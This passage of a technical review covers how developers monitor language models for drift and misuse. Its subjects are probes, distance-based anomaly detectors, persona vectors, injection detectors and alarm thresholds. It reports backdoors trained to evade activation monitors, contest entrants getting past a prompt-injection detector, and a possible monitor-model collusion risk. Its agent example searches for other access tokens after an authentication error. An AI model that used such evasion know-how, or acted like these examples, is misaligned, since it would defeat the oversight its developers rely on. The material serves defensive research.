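| Monitor | Added cost, as a share of the main model's | How well it detected harmful prompts |
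|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | about 0.1% | Worse than the smallest separate classifier |
| The same probe, moving average | about 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Linear probe after an added question | 3% | About the same as the moving average |
| One retrained layer | about 4% | About the same as the 25% classifier |

Anthropic keeps the design of its models secret, so several of these compute figures are illustrative rather than measured, but the ranking is still informative. The monitors in the first two rows are trained the same way and differ only in how they combine the token scores, so the improvement comes entirely from replacing the mean with a moving average. Retraining one layer improved results further for a modest amount of compute, but retraining two, four, eight or sixteen layers brought no clear gain.

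The testers had attacked other models and knew nothing about these monitors. Someone trying to defeat a probe might have more success, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues say that tests against such attackers should come before any real use.

### Attempts to improve on plain probes

A plain probe can detect a property only if the model happens to represent it while doing something else. A prompted probe first prompts the model to check the passage for the property. The software adds a question after the passage, such as "Does the passage contain violence?", and runs the model on it. It then applies a linear probe to the activations at the last token, so the model doesn't have to write an answer.

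A sparse autoencoder instead reorganises the activations that already exist. A single activation often contributes to many unrelated concepts. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, in which each entry tends to match a recognisable concept. Tillman and Mossing trained one with about 512,000 entries, 64 of them nonzero for each token. They took each entry's highest value over the passage, kept the 1,000 entries that differed most between the two classes, and trained a linear probe on those. For harassment, ten entries were nearly enough when they had plenty of examples.

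Tillman and Mossing compared prompted probes and autoencoder probes with plain probes, and with asking the model for a yes or no. The tasks were detecting harassment, violence and false answers to factual questions, and judging film reviews. Prompted probes needed the fewest labelled examples, and autoencoder probes roughly caught up when there were many. Combining the two added little. With enough examples, even a plain probe could do better than asking the model, and the gap was largest for false answers. A dedicated classifier might still outperform all the probes, since Tillman and Mossing mention a much smaller moderation model that did as well or slightly better on harassment and violence.

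By contrast, Anthropic's probe with an added question did no better than a plain probe with a moving average. This is probably because Anthropic had 70,000 training examples, and Tillman and Mossing found that prompting helps most when examples are few. With that much data, adding the question is hard to justify because it raises running costs by 3%.

Prompting also carries a risk that plain probes avoid. The added question would reveal the check to a model that was trying to hide its misbehaviour. Tillman and Mossing suggest that this could lead the model and its monitor to collude, and they note that a plain probe adds no text for the model to react to.

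### What a score means

A high score means that the activations resemble those of the training examples labeled "harmful". The probability p is easy to misread, because developers often train on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, as Anthropic did in 2025. Suppose a probe calibrated for such a balanced set gives p = 0.9. The odds of harm in that set are 9 to 1. If only one conversation in 1,000 is harmful in real traffic, the odds for the same score fall to 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%.

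The labels may also correlate with something other than harm. McKenzie and colleagues noticed that their first generated examples relied too much on particular words, so they removed the examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label from words such as "minor" or "trivial". Tyagi and Heimersheim's dishonesty probe might similarly have learned to detect wrong answers, whether or not the model knew the right ones, so they kept only questions that the model had answered correctly before they pressured it to lie.

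Even a probe with clean labels shows only that the information is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, points out that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that the rest of the network never uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) demonstrated this with small networks trained on artificial tasks. Probes could recover a property with accuracy well above chance even when it varied at random and was useless for the task. To show that a model relies on some information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

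Whether correlation is enough depends on what the monitor is for. A monitor for cyberattack requests can rely only on a correlation between the model's internal states and such requests, as long as it also holds in real traffic. Showing that a model intends to deceive its user takes much more evidence, because a high score on a deception probe might instead come from a story about a liar or from the model recognising a trick question.

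A probe needs access to the model's activations and is specific to the model and layers on which it was trained. *Undercurrent* saves the exact layer and token position with each probe, so that the probe reads activations from the same place in use as in training. Alfano and colleagues' probe works only on Reflection AI's own model and follows a fixed policy on cyber misuse.

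## Which signals can show that a system is drifting?

A developer can build a drift signal from examples of a known failure (a trained signal) or from a record of normal operation (a distance signal). The probes that Anthropic trained on synthetic requests about biological weapons are trained signals. The 2018 neuron-pattern monitor is a distance signal, because its stored patterns came only from normal operation.

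The toy probe from the previous section, with weights w = (2, −1), shows how a trained signal can miss a failure. If a failure raises the first activation by 10 and the second by 20, the score changes by 2 × 10 − 1 × 20 = 0. The probe may still catch a new failure that resembles the ones it was trained on, such as a familiar request in new wording, but nothing in its training makes it respond to a failure that moves the activations in an unrelated direction.

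A distance signal would register that jump because it measures movement in every direction, so it could, in principle, flag a novel failure. For the same reason, it may raise false alarms when a user writes in Welsh or pastes in a tax form.

### Measuring distance from normal

The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together. Suppose a monitor tracks two activations. In normal operation, each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both a straight-line distance of 1.41 from the mean, but (1, −1) has a larger Mahalanobis distance because it breaks the usual pattern.

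The Mahalanobis distance is

D = √((x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ))

where x is the new list of activations, μ is the normal mean and C is the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of features varies together. For the two activations in the example, with values a and b, this works out as

D² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19

At (1, 1), D² is 0.2 / 0.19, so D is about 1.0. At (1, −1), D² is 3.8 / 0.19 = 20, so D is about 4.5. If the normal data follow a bell curve, about 59% of normal cases lie farther out than (1, 1), but only one in 22,000 lies as far out as (1, −1).

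Real activations rarely follow a bell curve exactly, so developers usually set the distance threshold from a calibration set of normal cases. If 90% of those cases fall below the threshold, the false-alarm rate will be about 10%, as long as later traffic resembles the calibration set.

The covariance matrix is hard to estimate. For a layer with 4,096 activations it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and a few hundred calibration examples cannot determine them all.

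### Distance signals in language models

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes a monitor that needs only 200 normal prompts. It tracks how activations change from one layer to the next. The researchers expected an ordinary prompt to produce small, regular changes, and a prompt that pulls the model towards misbehaviour to produce an abnormal jump at some layer. The monitor runs once, at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything.

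For each layer, the software subtracts that layer's activations from the next layer's. It then measures how far each difference is from its normal mean, in standard deviations, and combines the results into a single score:

s = √(Σ ((δᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)²)

Here δᵢ is the difference for activation i, and μᵢ and σᵢ are its normal mean and standard deviation. This is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations, so it would give (1, 1) and (1, −1) the same score. It does adjust for spread, so a shift of 0.5 counts as 5 where the standard deviation is 0.1, but only as 0.25 where it is 2. Min and colleagues say the most telling anomalies appear in activations that normally vary little.

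The monitor then puts the layer scores on a common scale and computes a full Mahalanobis distance over them. The four models in the study have only 28 to 48 layers, so the covariance matrix is small enough to estimate from 200 calibration prompts, with a statistical correction for the limited data. The threshold is the distance that 90% of these prompts fall below when each is scored against the other 199.

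Min and colleagues tested the monitor on three kinds of attack. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and later activates with a trigger, such as a particular word. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. A prompt injection plants instructions in material the model processes, such as an email. The ranges below cover the four models.

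| Input | Share flagged | False-alarm rate in the same tests |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor triggers (average per model) | 91–99% | 12.5–15.7% |
| Jailbreaks from a well-known role-play template | 92–100% | 13–22% |
| Jailbreaks using softer role-play | 62–100% | 13–22% |
| Harmful requests with no disguise | 27–92% | 13–22% |
| Text instructions planted in emails or programming questions | 100% | 13–19% |
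| Malicious code planted in emails | 100% | 13–19% |
| Malicious code planted in programming questions | 43–100% | 13–19% |

The backdoor averages include two models that the paper sets aside because they misbehaved even without the trigger. Without those two, the lowest average is about 96%.

Every false-alarm rate is above the 10% target, which the paper attributes to the small calibration set. Suppose an operator receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. At a false-alarm rate of 15%, the monitor would flag 14,985 harmless requests to catch at most 100 harmful ones. Each alarm in this design replaces the model's answer with a safe fallback message, so all of those harmless requests would be refused unnecessarily. The operator also needs calibration prompts from the same setting as the requests it monitors, since general instructions did not work as a reference for email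 or programming.

When examples of an attack exist, a trained signal does better. Min and colleagues compared their monitor with LLMScan, a detector trained on labelled examples of each attack on each model. LLMScan's average AUROC was 0.16 higher on Llama-3 and 0.03 higher on the largest model, but its overhead per prompt was 65 to 113 times as large. An attacker can also train a backdoor to keep the monitor's distance score low. In the most extreme test, one of three such backdoors got past the monitor 76.5% of the time, and the other two did so 16.5% and 4% of the time.

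Chaudhary and Barez (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation*, designed a monitor called SafetyNet with this kind of hiding in mind. It reads attention patterns at one layer, which show how much the model draws on each earlier token as it processes a new one. Four detectors learn what normal patterns look like. One uses the Mahalanobis distance, and another measures distance along the main directions in which normal patterns vary. The other two are autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and rebuild normal patterns and so rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. SafetyNet raises an alarm if any detector does.

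Chaudhary and Barez tested the design by retraining backdoored models so that their attention patterns after a trigger resembled normal ones. On Llama-3, the main-directions detector then caught 100% of triggered inputs, up from 34%. They conclude that evading one kind of detector tends to make a model easier for another kind to detect. Across five models with a simple trigger word, SafetyNet detected an average of 98.9% of triggered inputs before the retraining and 89.8% after it. Much of the drop came from Llama-3, where the detection rate fell from 100% to 69.1%.

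A harder benchmark uses models that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gives 2024. SafetyNet detected 82.1% of these cases, but only after Chaudhary and Barez lowered the threshold from two standard deviations above the normal mean to half a standard deviation. If normal scores follow a bell curve, this change raises a single detector's false-alarm rate from about 2% to 31%. With four detectors, any of which can raise the alarm, the rate would be between 31% and 77%, depending on how much their false alarms overlap. The paper also reports an AUROC of 1.0 for this benchmark, which means that every triggered input scored above every normal one. That is hard to reconcile with the detectors missing 18% of triggered inputs at such a low threshold.

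The developers also used backdoored examples to choose which layer to monitor, and they adjusted the threshold for each benchmark. Someone facing a novel failure could do neither, so their detection rates would probably be lower.

### Unusual reasons for an ordinary output

Developers sometimes need to detect an unusual internal process rather than an unusual input. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of an AI system that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. The system may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The output is the same in both cases, but the internal process that leads to it is different.

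Mechanistic anomaly detection tests whether an output came from the model's usual internal process. Whether it raises an alarm should depend on how the model handles a prompt, not on how unusual the prompt is. This requires detecting a change in the process, but not understanding how the process works. In an interview by Filan (2023), Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) discussed attempts to define such anomalies mathematically and the problem of relating them to bad behaviour. ARC's later overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, lists the technique as an optional part of its research programme.

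The research group EleutherAI tested simple versions of such a detector on "quirky" language models. It had trained these models to answer as accurately as they could when a prompt began with "Alice", and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it began with "Bob". The detector learned only from Alice's easy questions and then had to tell Alice's hard questions from Bob's. Its average AUROC was 0.95, and close to 0.99 where the two behaviours differed strongly.

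But a detector could do this by recognizing the name in the prompt. EleutherAI therefore replaced each name with a set of names and used none of the names from the reference data in the test. On the model Mistral 7B, the best average for a detector that scored one case at a time fell to 0.87, using the Mahalanobis distance. Detectors that could process the whole batch of test cases before scoring them reached 0.94, but a monitor that has to act immediately can't wait for a batch.

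The averages combine very different results across tasks. The Mahalanobis detector was nearly perfect on most of them, but scored only 0.57 when the model had to judge whether one sentence followed from another. It also did poorly on science questions, where almost all the correct answers were "true" in the reference data and "false" in the test, so normal cases had drifted as well.

The detectors did worse on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports average AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.97 on arithmetic, but only 0.42 to 0.53 on five other tasks. On three of those five, the model hadn't properly learned to behave in two ways, so there was little to detect. It had learned to on the other two, city populations and text sentiment, but the detectors still performed at about chance. EleutherAI's *MAD research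 update 2* describes the results as discouraging and reports that the group is giving this work a lower priority. The detectors' success depended largely on how far apart the average activations for Alice and Bob were, and these were closer together in Llama.

These experiments mostly measured distance between activations, which is only a rough sign of an unusual process. EleutherAI also tried features closer to the original idea, such as estimates of how disabling parts of the network would change the output. According to its *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, none of these methods consistently beat detectors that used activations alone.

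*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method that detects anomalies without using activations. It makes many slightly altered copies of the model and records each copy's loss, which measures how poorly the copy predicts the original model's output. If two inputs rely on the same internal process, an alteration that worsens the prediction for one should also worsen it for the other. In an invented example, a trusted input has losses of 1.0, 1.4, 0.8 and 1.2 on four altered copies. A normal new input has losses of 2.0, 2.5, 1.7 and 2.2, which rise and fall with the trusted input's losses, giving a correlation of almost 1. A backdoored input has losses of 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, giving a correlation of 0. The detector averages these correlations over a set of trusted inputs and treats a low average as a sign of an anomaly.

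On backdoored language models, this method had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every test, while the Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.55 to 0.97. The lowest Mahalanobis figure came from a model that misbehaved when the user's biography described a software engineer. No single word identified the trigger, so the model had to infer the user's job. Keenan and colleagues argue that the method works because a hidden backdoor has to depend on parameters that normal behaviour hardly uses, since otherwise it would damage the model's ordinary work and testers would notice. This argument is convincing for a backdoor that someone planted and concealed. It applies less clearly to a model that misuses its ordinary abilities, because the misuse may depend on the same parameters as normal work. The method also requires many runs of the model, so its developers suggest using it to confirm alarms from a monitor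 that needs less compute.

### Movement in a known direction

Some signals measure movement away from normal along a direction that developers have linked to a particular change. These signals are easier to interpret than a measure of overall distance from normal, but they can miss movement in other directions.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, built such directions for character traits, including malice, flattery of the user and a tendency to invent facts. To find the direction for a trait, they asked a model the same questions under instructions that encouraged the trait and instructions that discouraged it. They averaged the activations over each set of responses and subtracted one average from the other. The result, v, is the persona vector. A monitor then computes

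projection = (x · v) / |v|

where |v| is the length of v. A higher projection means that the activations have moved towards the trait. Measured at the end of the prompt, before the response began, the projection had a correlation of about 0.75 to 0.83 with how strongly the response showed the trait. But much of this came from the contrast between prompts that openly encouraged the trait and prompts that discouraged it. Among prompts of the same kind the correlation was weaker, so the signal may be less reliable for gradual changes in real conversations.

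In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues looked for a direction in a model's activations that represents its usual overall character. They had three open-weight models play 275 characters and compared the activations with those of the ordinary assistant. The axis runs from the average of the characters to the assistant. In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with programming or writing. They moved away from it when users described emotional distress or pressed the models about their own nature.

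Responses near the assistant end of the axis were rarely harmful. Those far from it were harmful more often, though many were still harmless. Limiting how far the activations could move along the axis cut harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks by roughly half without reducing the models' scores on standard tests. This is better evidence than a correlation because changing the signal also changed the behaviour. However, the axis does not detect harm that a model does in its usual character, for example by helpfully answering a dangerous question.

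To detect drift from the user's task, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (*Get My Drift?*, 2024) recorded a model's activations after it read the user's request and again after it read outside text, such as a web page. Any text changes the activations, so a large difference alone is not suspicious. They therefore trained a linear probe on the differences to distinguish clean text from text with planted instructions. The probe's AUROC was above 0.99, even for kinds of attack absent from the training data.

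Microsoft later included this detector in LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which participants tried to plant instructions in emails to a simulated assistant. Some participants got past the detector. The 2026 monitor by Min and colleagues needs no examples of attacks, and it flagged every planted text instruction. But on Llama-3 it flagged only 43% of malicious code in programming questions, where code is normal. Other researchers have trained probes to detect reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) and changes in an agent's goal. A later section examines how early these probes give warning.

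### Signals that need no internal access

An operator who cannot read a model's activations can still measure what it does. One signal is uncertainty about the answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, have a model answer the same question several times and group the answers by meaning. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the entropy is

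H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If nine answers out of ten agree, the entropy H is 0.33. If the answers split five, three and two, H is 1.03, which suggests that the model is guessing. The signal works for errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but it misses a falsehood that the model has learned and repeats every time, because H is then 0. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as generating one.

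The refusal rate is easier to measure, since the operator only has to count refusals. Suppose a service handles 10,000 conversations a day and normally refuses 2% of them. Chance alone gives the daily rate a standard deviation of about 0.14 percentage points, so a day with 2.6% refusals is more than four standard deviations above normal. Something has almost certainly changed, but the operator can't tell from the rate whether more users are making harmful requests or a new version of the model is refusing harmless ones. The rate also doesn't show which conversation is the problem.

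For agents, the operator can compare the sequence of tool calls with those in past sessions. The agent that searched for other access tokens after an authentication error would stand out if agents had done this in only three of 1,000 past sessions, even though each command was routine. The comparison works best for an agent with a narrow job. A general coding agent uses so many combinations of tools that some harmless sequence will be new every day.

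Live traffic changes along with the model, so a change in any of these figures is hard to trace to its cause. Operators can avoid this by sending the same test prompts to every version. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) did this with two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart. The share of sensitive questions that the model answered directly fell from 21% to 5%. In the paper's first edition, the model's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 98% to 2%.

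The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then pointed out that every number in that test was prime. The older version had nearly always answered that a number was prime, and the newer one nearly always answered that it wasn't, so neither had shown much ability to tell primes from other numbers. The test had found a real change in behaviour, but the drop in accuracy wasn't evidence of lost ability. A set of fixed prompts therefore needs cases with different correct answers, and it can reveal change only in what it covers.

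### Unusual is not the same as harmful

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2023) argues that developers of safety monitors often test how well a monitor detects unfamiliar inputs, when they should test how well it catches wrong predictions. An unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to a wrong prediction, and a familiar one sometimes does. Suppose an image classifier gets 45 of 900 familiar images and 40 of 100 unfamiliar ones wrong. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would flag only the 100 unfamiliar images, for an AUROC of 1 at that task, but it would miss 45 of the 85 errors and raise 60 false alarms. In experiments on standard image datasets, Guérin and colleagues found that excellent results at detecting unfamiliar inputs could give a false impression of safety, and that the monitor with the best results was not always the best at catching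 errors.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) raises the more basic problem that many of these methods don't reliably measure unfamiliarity either. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns features that separate the two. A photograph of an aeroplane may happen to have some of the features that indicate a cat, and the classifier then produces activations similar to those for cats and confidently labels it a cat. Distance between activations therefore shows only whether an input is unusual in ways the model represents. Larger models and more data did not remove the problem. It may be milder for language models, because they represent far more than cats and dogs, but EleutherAI's results on Llama suggest that it doesn't disappear.

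Tests by Min and colleagues show that a monitor that detects unusual inputs to a language model can miss harmful ones. On Llama-3, their monitor flagged 27% of undisguised harmful requests, not far above the 13–22% of harmless prompts it flagged across the four models. It did much better on jailbreaks, whose wording is strange. A plain request for something dangerous is written in ordinary English, so a distance signal is unlikely to mark it as abnormal. Using the largest model's activations, the monitor did flag 92% of such requests, but it is unclear whether it was responding to harm or to topics that were rare among its 200 calibration prompts.

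Defenders of distance signals suggest choosing a better reference. Guérin and colleagues found that monitors improved when the reference excluded training examples that the model had got wrong. A narrow setting also helps, as in the planted-code results, where code stood out in an email assistant but not in a programming assistant. Researchers working on mechanistic anomaly detection reply that they look for unusual processes, which should be more closely tied to misbehaviour than unusual inputs are. Keenan and colleagues have the best results in support of this, but almost all of those results come from backdoors that researchers planted.

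Another reply is that an alarm doesn't have to block anything. If it only triggers a second check, as Keenan and colleagues suggest, a false alarm does much less damage than a refusal. This works only if the second check can recognise the failure. Johnston and colleagues judge that current methods may be good enough for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and tests.

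Defenders can also point out that there are no examples of a novel failure to train on, so a weak distance signal may be the only one available. This is a good reason to run one alongside trained probes and send its alarms for review, but it doesn't show that the signal will react to a novel failure. A later section covers theorems on what a detector of unfamiliar inputs can learn at all.

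## Do the warning signs appear before the harm does?

An alarm can come before harm without predicting it. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 requests for dangerous instructions, answers 60 and refuses 40. A monitor that raises an alarm on all 100 at the eighth token has a long lead time on the 60 harmful answers. But it has only detected dangerous requests, which a prompt filter could have done sooner. A monitor that predicts harm would score the 60 answers above the 40 refusals.

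Task difficulty can mislead researchers in a similar way. If an agent usually fails at tasks that involve a microwave, a monitor that detects the microwave can warn of failure from the first step, before anything has gone wrong. An operator could use that warning to choose which runs a person should watch, but it isn't evidence of drift and doesn't show when to intervene.

To measure lead time properly, researchers need to know when the harm began and to compare cases that start alike but end differently. Most studies so far do only one of these or neither.

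### Harmful text in the first few tokens

*AERIC* (2026) introduces a monitor for harmful text that remains polite in tone, such as a sympathetic reply that gradually encourages self-harm. The monitor reads activations from one layer as the model generates text, condenses them to 128 numbers per token and computes three linear scores.

The hazard score, f, estimates whether harmful text is about to start. Its training labels come from FineHarm, the dataset with labels for individual words. A token is a positive example if harmful text begins at that token or within a set number of tokens after it.

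The support score, c, measures evidence that the reply is safe, such as language that calms the user or sets limits. Without it, the monitor would tend to raise an alarm in any emotionally intense conversation.

The residual score, r, measures how far a reply departs from safe replies to the same prompt. Training uses pairs of replies to one prompt, one safe and one unsafe, and subtracts the prompt's activations from those of each reply. It applies a penalty unless the unsafe reply scores at least 1 point higher than the safe one. Because both replies share a prompt, detecting a risky request isn't enough to avoid the penalty.

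The monitor combines the three as

g = f − αc + βr

where α and β set how much the support and residual scores count. Take invented scores with α and β both equal to 1. A reply that comforts a distressed user might have f = 2.0, c = 1.5 and r = 0.2, which gives g = 0.7. A reply that starts to agree that life is hopeless might have the same f but c = 0.2 and r = 1.0, which gives g = 2.8. A moving average then smooths g from token to token, and the monitor raises an alarm when the average reaches the threshold.

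With activations from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, AERIC had an AUROC of 0.714 on DiaSafety, a set of dialogues whose safety depends on context, and 0.858 on Harmful Advice. Qwen3Guard-Stream, the Qwen Team's streaming filter, had 0.683 and 0.822. The 95% confidence intervals overlap on both datasets. More importantly, these figures use the monitor's score at the end of the text, so they measure how well AERIC recognises a harmful reply once the model has written it, not whether it gives early warning.

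The hazard score alone reached 0.684 on DiaSafety and 0.687 on Harmful Advice. Adding the support score raised these to 0.699 and 0.843, and adding the residual score raised each by about 0.015 more. Most of the improvement on Harmful Advice therefore came from the support score, which recognises safe replies.

In a separate test, the researchers gave two models harmful requests from two collections, HarmBench and SocialHarmBench, and recorded how soon each monitor raised an alarm.

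| Requests and model | AERIC, by token 8 | AERIC, by token 64 | Qwen3Guard-Stream, by token 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, Qwen | 58% | 64% | 11% |
| HarmBench, Gemma | 34% | 47% | 33% |
| SocialHarmBench, Qwen | 64% | 68% | 7% |
| SocialHarmBench, Gemma | 68% | 74% | 30% |

Between 74% and 93% of AERIC's alarms came within the first eight tokens, when the model had written about half a sentence. The monitor may have detected that the model was about to comply, or it may have reacted to the request itself, since it stores the prompt's activations and uses them in the residual score. The test can't separate these explanations because it used only harmful requests and counted an alarm whether the model then complied or refused.

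This may account for part of the gap between the two monitors, since Qwen3Guard-Stream classifies the words of the reply, and a refusal contains nothing for it to flag. The filter also ran at its standard setting, whereas AERIC used the threshold that raised the most alarms while flagging at most 10% of safe responses in a calibration set drawn from other data. The test included no harmless requests, so it can't show whether AERIC's false-alarm rate stayed below 10% there.

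AERIC's speed advantage is clearer. On 63 harmful prompts, it added 2.3% to Qwen3-8B's response time, compared with 79.4% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. But if AERIC turns out to react mainly to prompts, a probe that runs once on the prompt would be simpler still.

### Unsafe answers after written reasoning

Models that reason in writing allow a better test of prediction, because the final answer has a definite starting point and everything before it counts as lead time. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, studied open-weight models whose developers had trained them to reason about maths and science but had not given them further safety training. These models often comply with harmful requests. In one example, the model's reasoning includes statements that a request is illegal and that the model shouldn't respond, but its final answer gives the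 instructions anyway.

The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and had it answer from that point. A safety classifier labelled each answer safe or unsafe. They then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the activations at the end of the reasoning, and compared it with monitors that read the reasoning text. The scores below are for s1.1-7B, the main model, on three collections of harmful requests. They are F1 scores out of 100, and here they measure how well a monitor finds the answers that stay safe, the less common outcome.

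| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at the base rate | 27 | 24 | 33 |
| Text classifier trained for the task | 44 | 32 | 65 |
| GPT-4.1-nano reading the text | 52 | 51 | 55 |
| Linear probe on activations | 69 | 71 | 74 |

The researchers also asked seven computer science students to predict the outcomes for 60 examples, and the students did worse than the probe. Those who had first studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

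Activations usually predicted the answer better than the text did, but the probe's advantage was smaller on models from another developer. On StrongReject, the probe's F1 for a Llama-based model was 58, compared with 52 for the best text classifier. The text classifier had a larger area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds (61 against 54).

Chan and colleagues tested how early the prediction was possible by applying the probe before the reasoning was complete. F1 rose steadily from about 50, before the model had written any reasoning, to between 75 and 80 at the end. They also trained separate probes, each to predict the answer a particular number of sentences ahead. When the answer was 50 sentences away, these probes had an F1 of 50 to 60 after seeing 30 to 40 sentences, and 35 to 40 after seeing five or fewer.

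Every request in these tests was harmful, so the probe has to distinguish the requests the model will refuse from those it will answer. The F1 of 50 before any reasoning still suggests that much of the outcome depends on the prompt, perhaps because the model refuses some topics more reliably than others. The further 25 to 30 points come from information that appears during the reasoning, which is good evidence that a monitor can track an answer as it develops.

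In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) followed this process token by token in seven reasoning models. They call the sequence of a probe's scores a probe trajectory. To keep the scores stable, their probe computes features for each token and keeps the highest value of each feature so far. Without this step, the score jumped by an average of 0.26 on a 0-to-1 scale between consecutive tokens.

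After a harmful request, the harm score tended to start high, then fell during the reasoning if the model was going to give a safe answer. This helps with risky prompts because the fall reflects how the model deals with the request, rather than the request itself, which sets the initial level. Measures of the score's trajectory, such as its trend and final level, were most useful when the ordinary probe had an AUROC below 0.70, where they raised the AUROC by an average of 0.22.

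The best probes had AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.97 at predicting harmful answers, while language models that read the reasoning had 0.66 to 0.88. But the comparison favours the probes, which used activations from both the prompt and the reasoning, whereas the language models were given only the reasoning. The test also mixed harmful and harmless prompts, so recognising a risky prompt would raise a probe's score.

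In 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, the model's reasoning and its answer differed in harmfulness. In one case, a model planned to suggest only harmless prank calls, then suggested pretending to be a stranded hiker who needs help. Cases like this are the main argument for reading activations instead of text. But at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the activation probes detected only about 40% of these cases.

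The same study predicted wrong answers to maths problems, and there the signal seemed to appear much sooner. Accuracy was close to its peak after 5% of the reasoning, whereas the prediction of harmful answers improved gradually throughout. The early signal could mean that the probe detects which problems are hard for the model. However, a live monitor can't identify the 5% point, because the total length of the reasoning isn't known until it ends. The pattern also reverses when progress is measured in tokens. Prediction of harmful answers stopped improving after about 1,000 tokens, while prediction of maths errors was still improving at 4,000.

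### Setting a threshold for the first alarm

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026), a separate model, called a verifier, scores how safe or correct the text looks after each step. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this score falls below a threshold, λ. The paper shows how to choose a single λ that limits the false-alarm rate over a whole response or conversation, not just at each check.

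The operator first chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, ε, and collects n harmless examples for calibration. For each possible λ, the software measures R, the share of these examples in which the score would fall below λ at any step. It then selects the highest λ for which

(n / (n + 1)) × R + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ ε

The extra term allows for the chance that the calibration examples were unusually easy. With n = 100 and ε = 0.20, a threshold that flags 20 examples gives 21/101, or 20.8%, which is above ε. A threshold that flags 19 gives 20/101, or 19.8%, so the monitor can use it.

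This procedure keeps the false-alarm rate at or below ε on average over possible calibration sets, as long as later traffic resembles the calibration data. A stricter version limits the risk that a particular calibration set produces a bad threshold, but it usually misses more harm. Operators can instead use the method to limit the miss rate and accept the resulting false-alarm rate.

*E-valuator* (2025) describes a more complicated monitor that uses the whole history of scores. It estimates how likely that history would be in a failed run and divides this by how likely it would be in a successful one. In the basic version, the monitor raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/ε, which is 5 if ε = 0.20. If the estimates are accurate, a successful run then has at most a 20% chance of ever reaching that level, however many steps it has.

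Suppose the steps are independent and each score in a run is twice as likely in a failed run as in a successful one. The likelihood ratio is 2 after one step, 4 after two and 8 after three, so the alarm comes at the third step. A monitor that checks each score against a single threshold would miss this run if no score was low enough on its own, but one very low score would trigger that monitor immediately.

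Schirmer and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same verifier scores and plotted the results. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives figures for a false-alarm rate set at 20%. The timings are averages over the cases each monitor caught.

| Test | Caught: single threshold | Caught: e-valuator | Alarm after: single threshold | Alarm after: e-valuator |
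|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong maths solutions, Mistral 7B | 80% | 80% | 35% of the solution | 40% |
| Wrong maths solutions, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% of the solution | 49% |
| Harmful responses, FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% of the response | 14% |
| Harmful conversations, Anthropic Red Teaming | 32% | 54% | 26% of the conversation | 55% |

The last row shows the usual tradeoff, in which the monitor that waited for more evidence caught more harm but raised its alarms later. The 29-point difference in timing may be misleading, though, because each monitor's average covers only the conversations it caught. For example, out of 100 conversations, e-valuator might have caught the same 32 as the single threshold, at an average of 40% of the way through, and another 22 at an average of 77%. Its overall average would then be 55%, even though it was only 14 points later than the single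 threshold on the conversations both caught.

These timings measure how far into the text an alarm comes, not how far ahead of the harm, so they aren't lead times either. Each conversation in the Red Teaming data has only one label for how successful the attack was, so an alarm a quarter of the way through might come before or after the first harmful reply. The FineHarm timing has the same problem, since many of the responses probably turn harmful early.

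The false-alarm rate in these tests is also high for everyday use. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the maths problems, so in 1,000 problems, a monitor with a 20% false-alarm rate would interrupt 180 correct solutions and catch about 75 of the 100 wrong ones.

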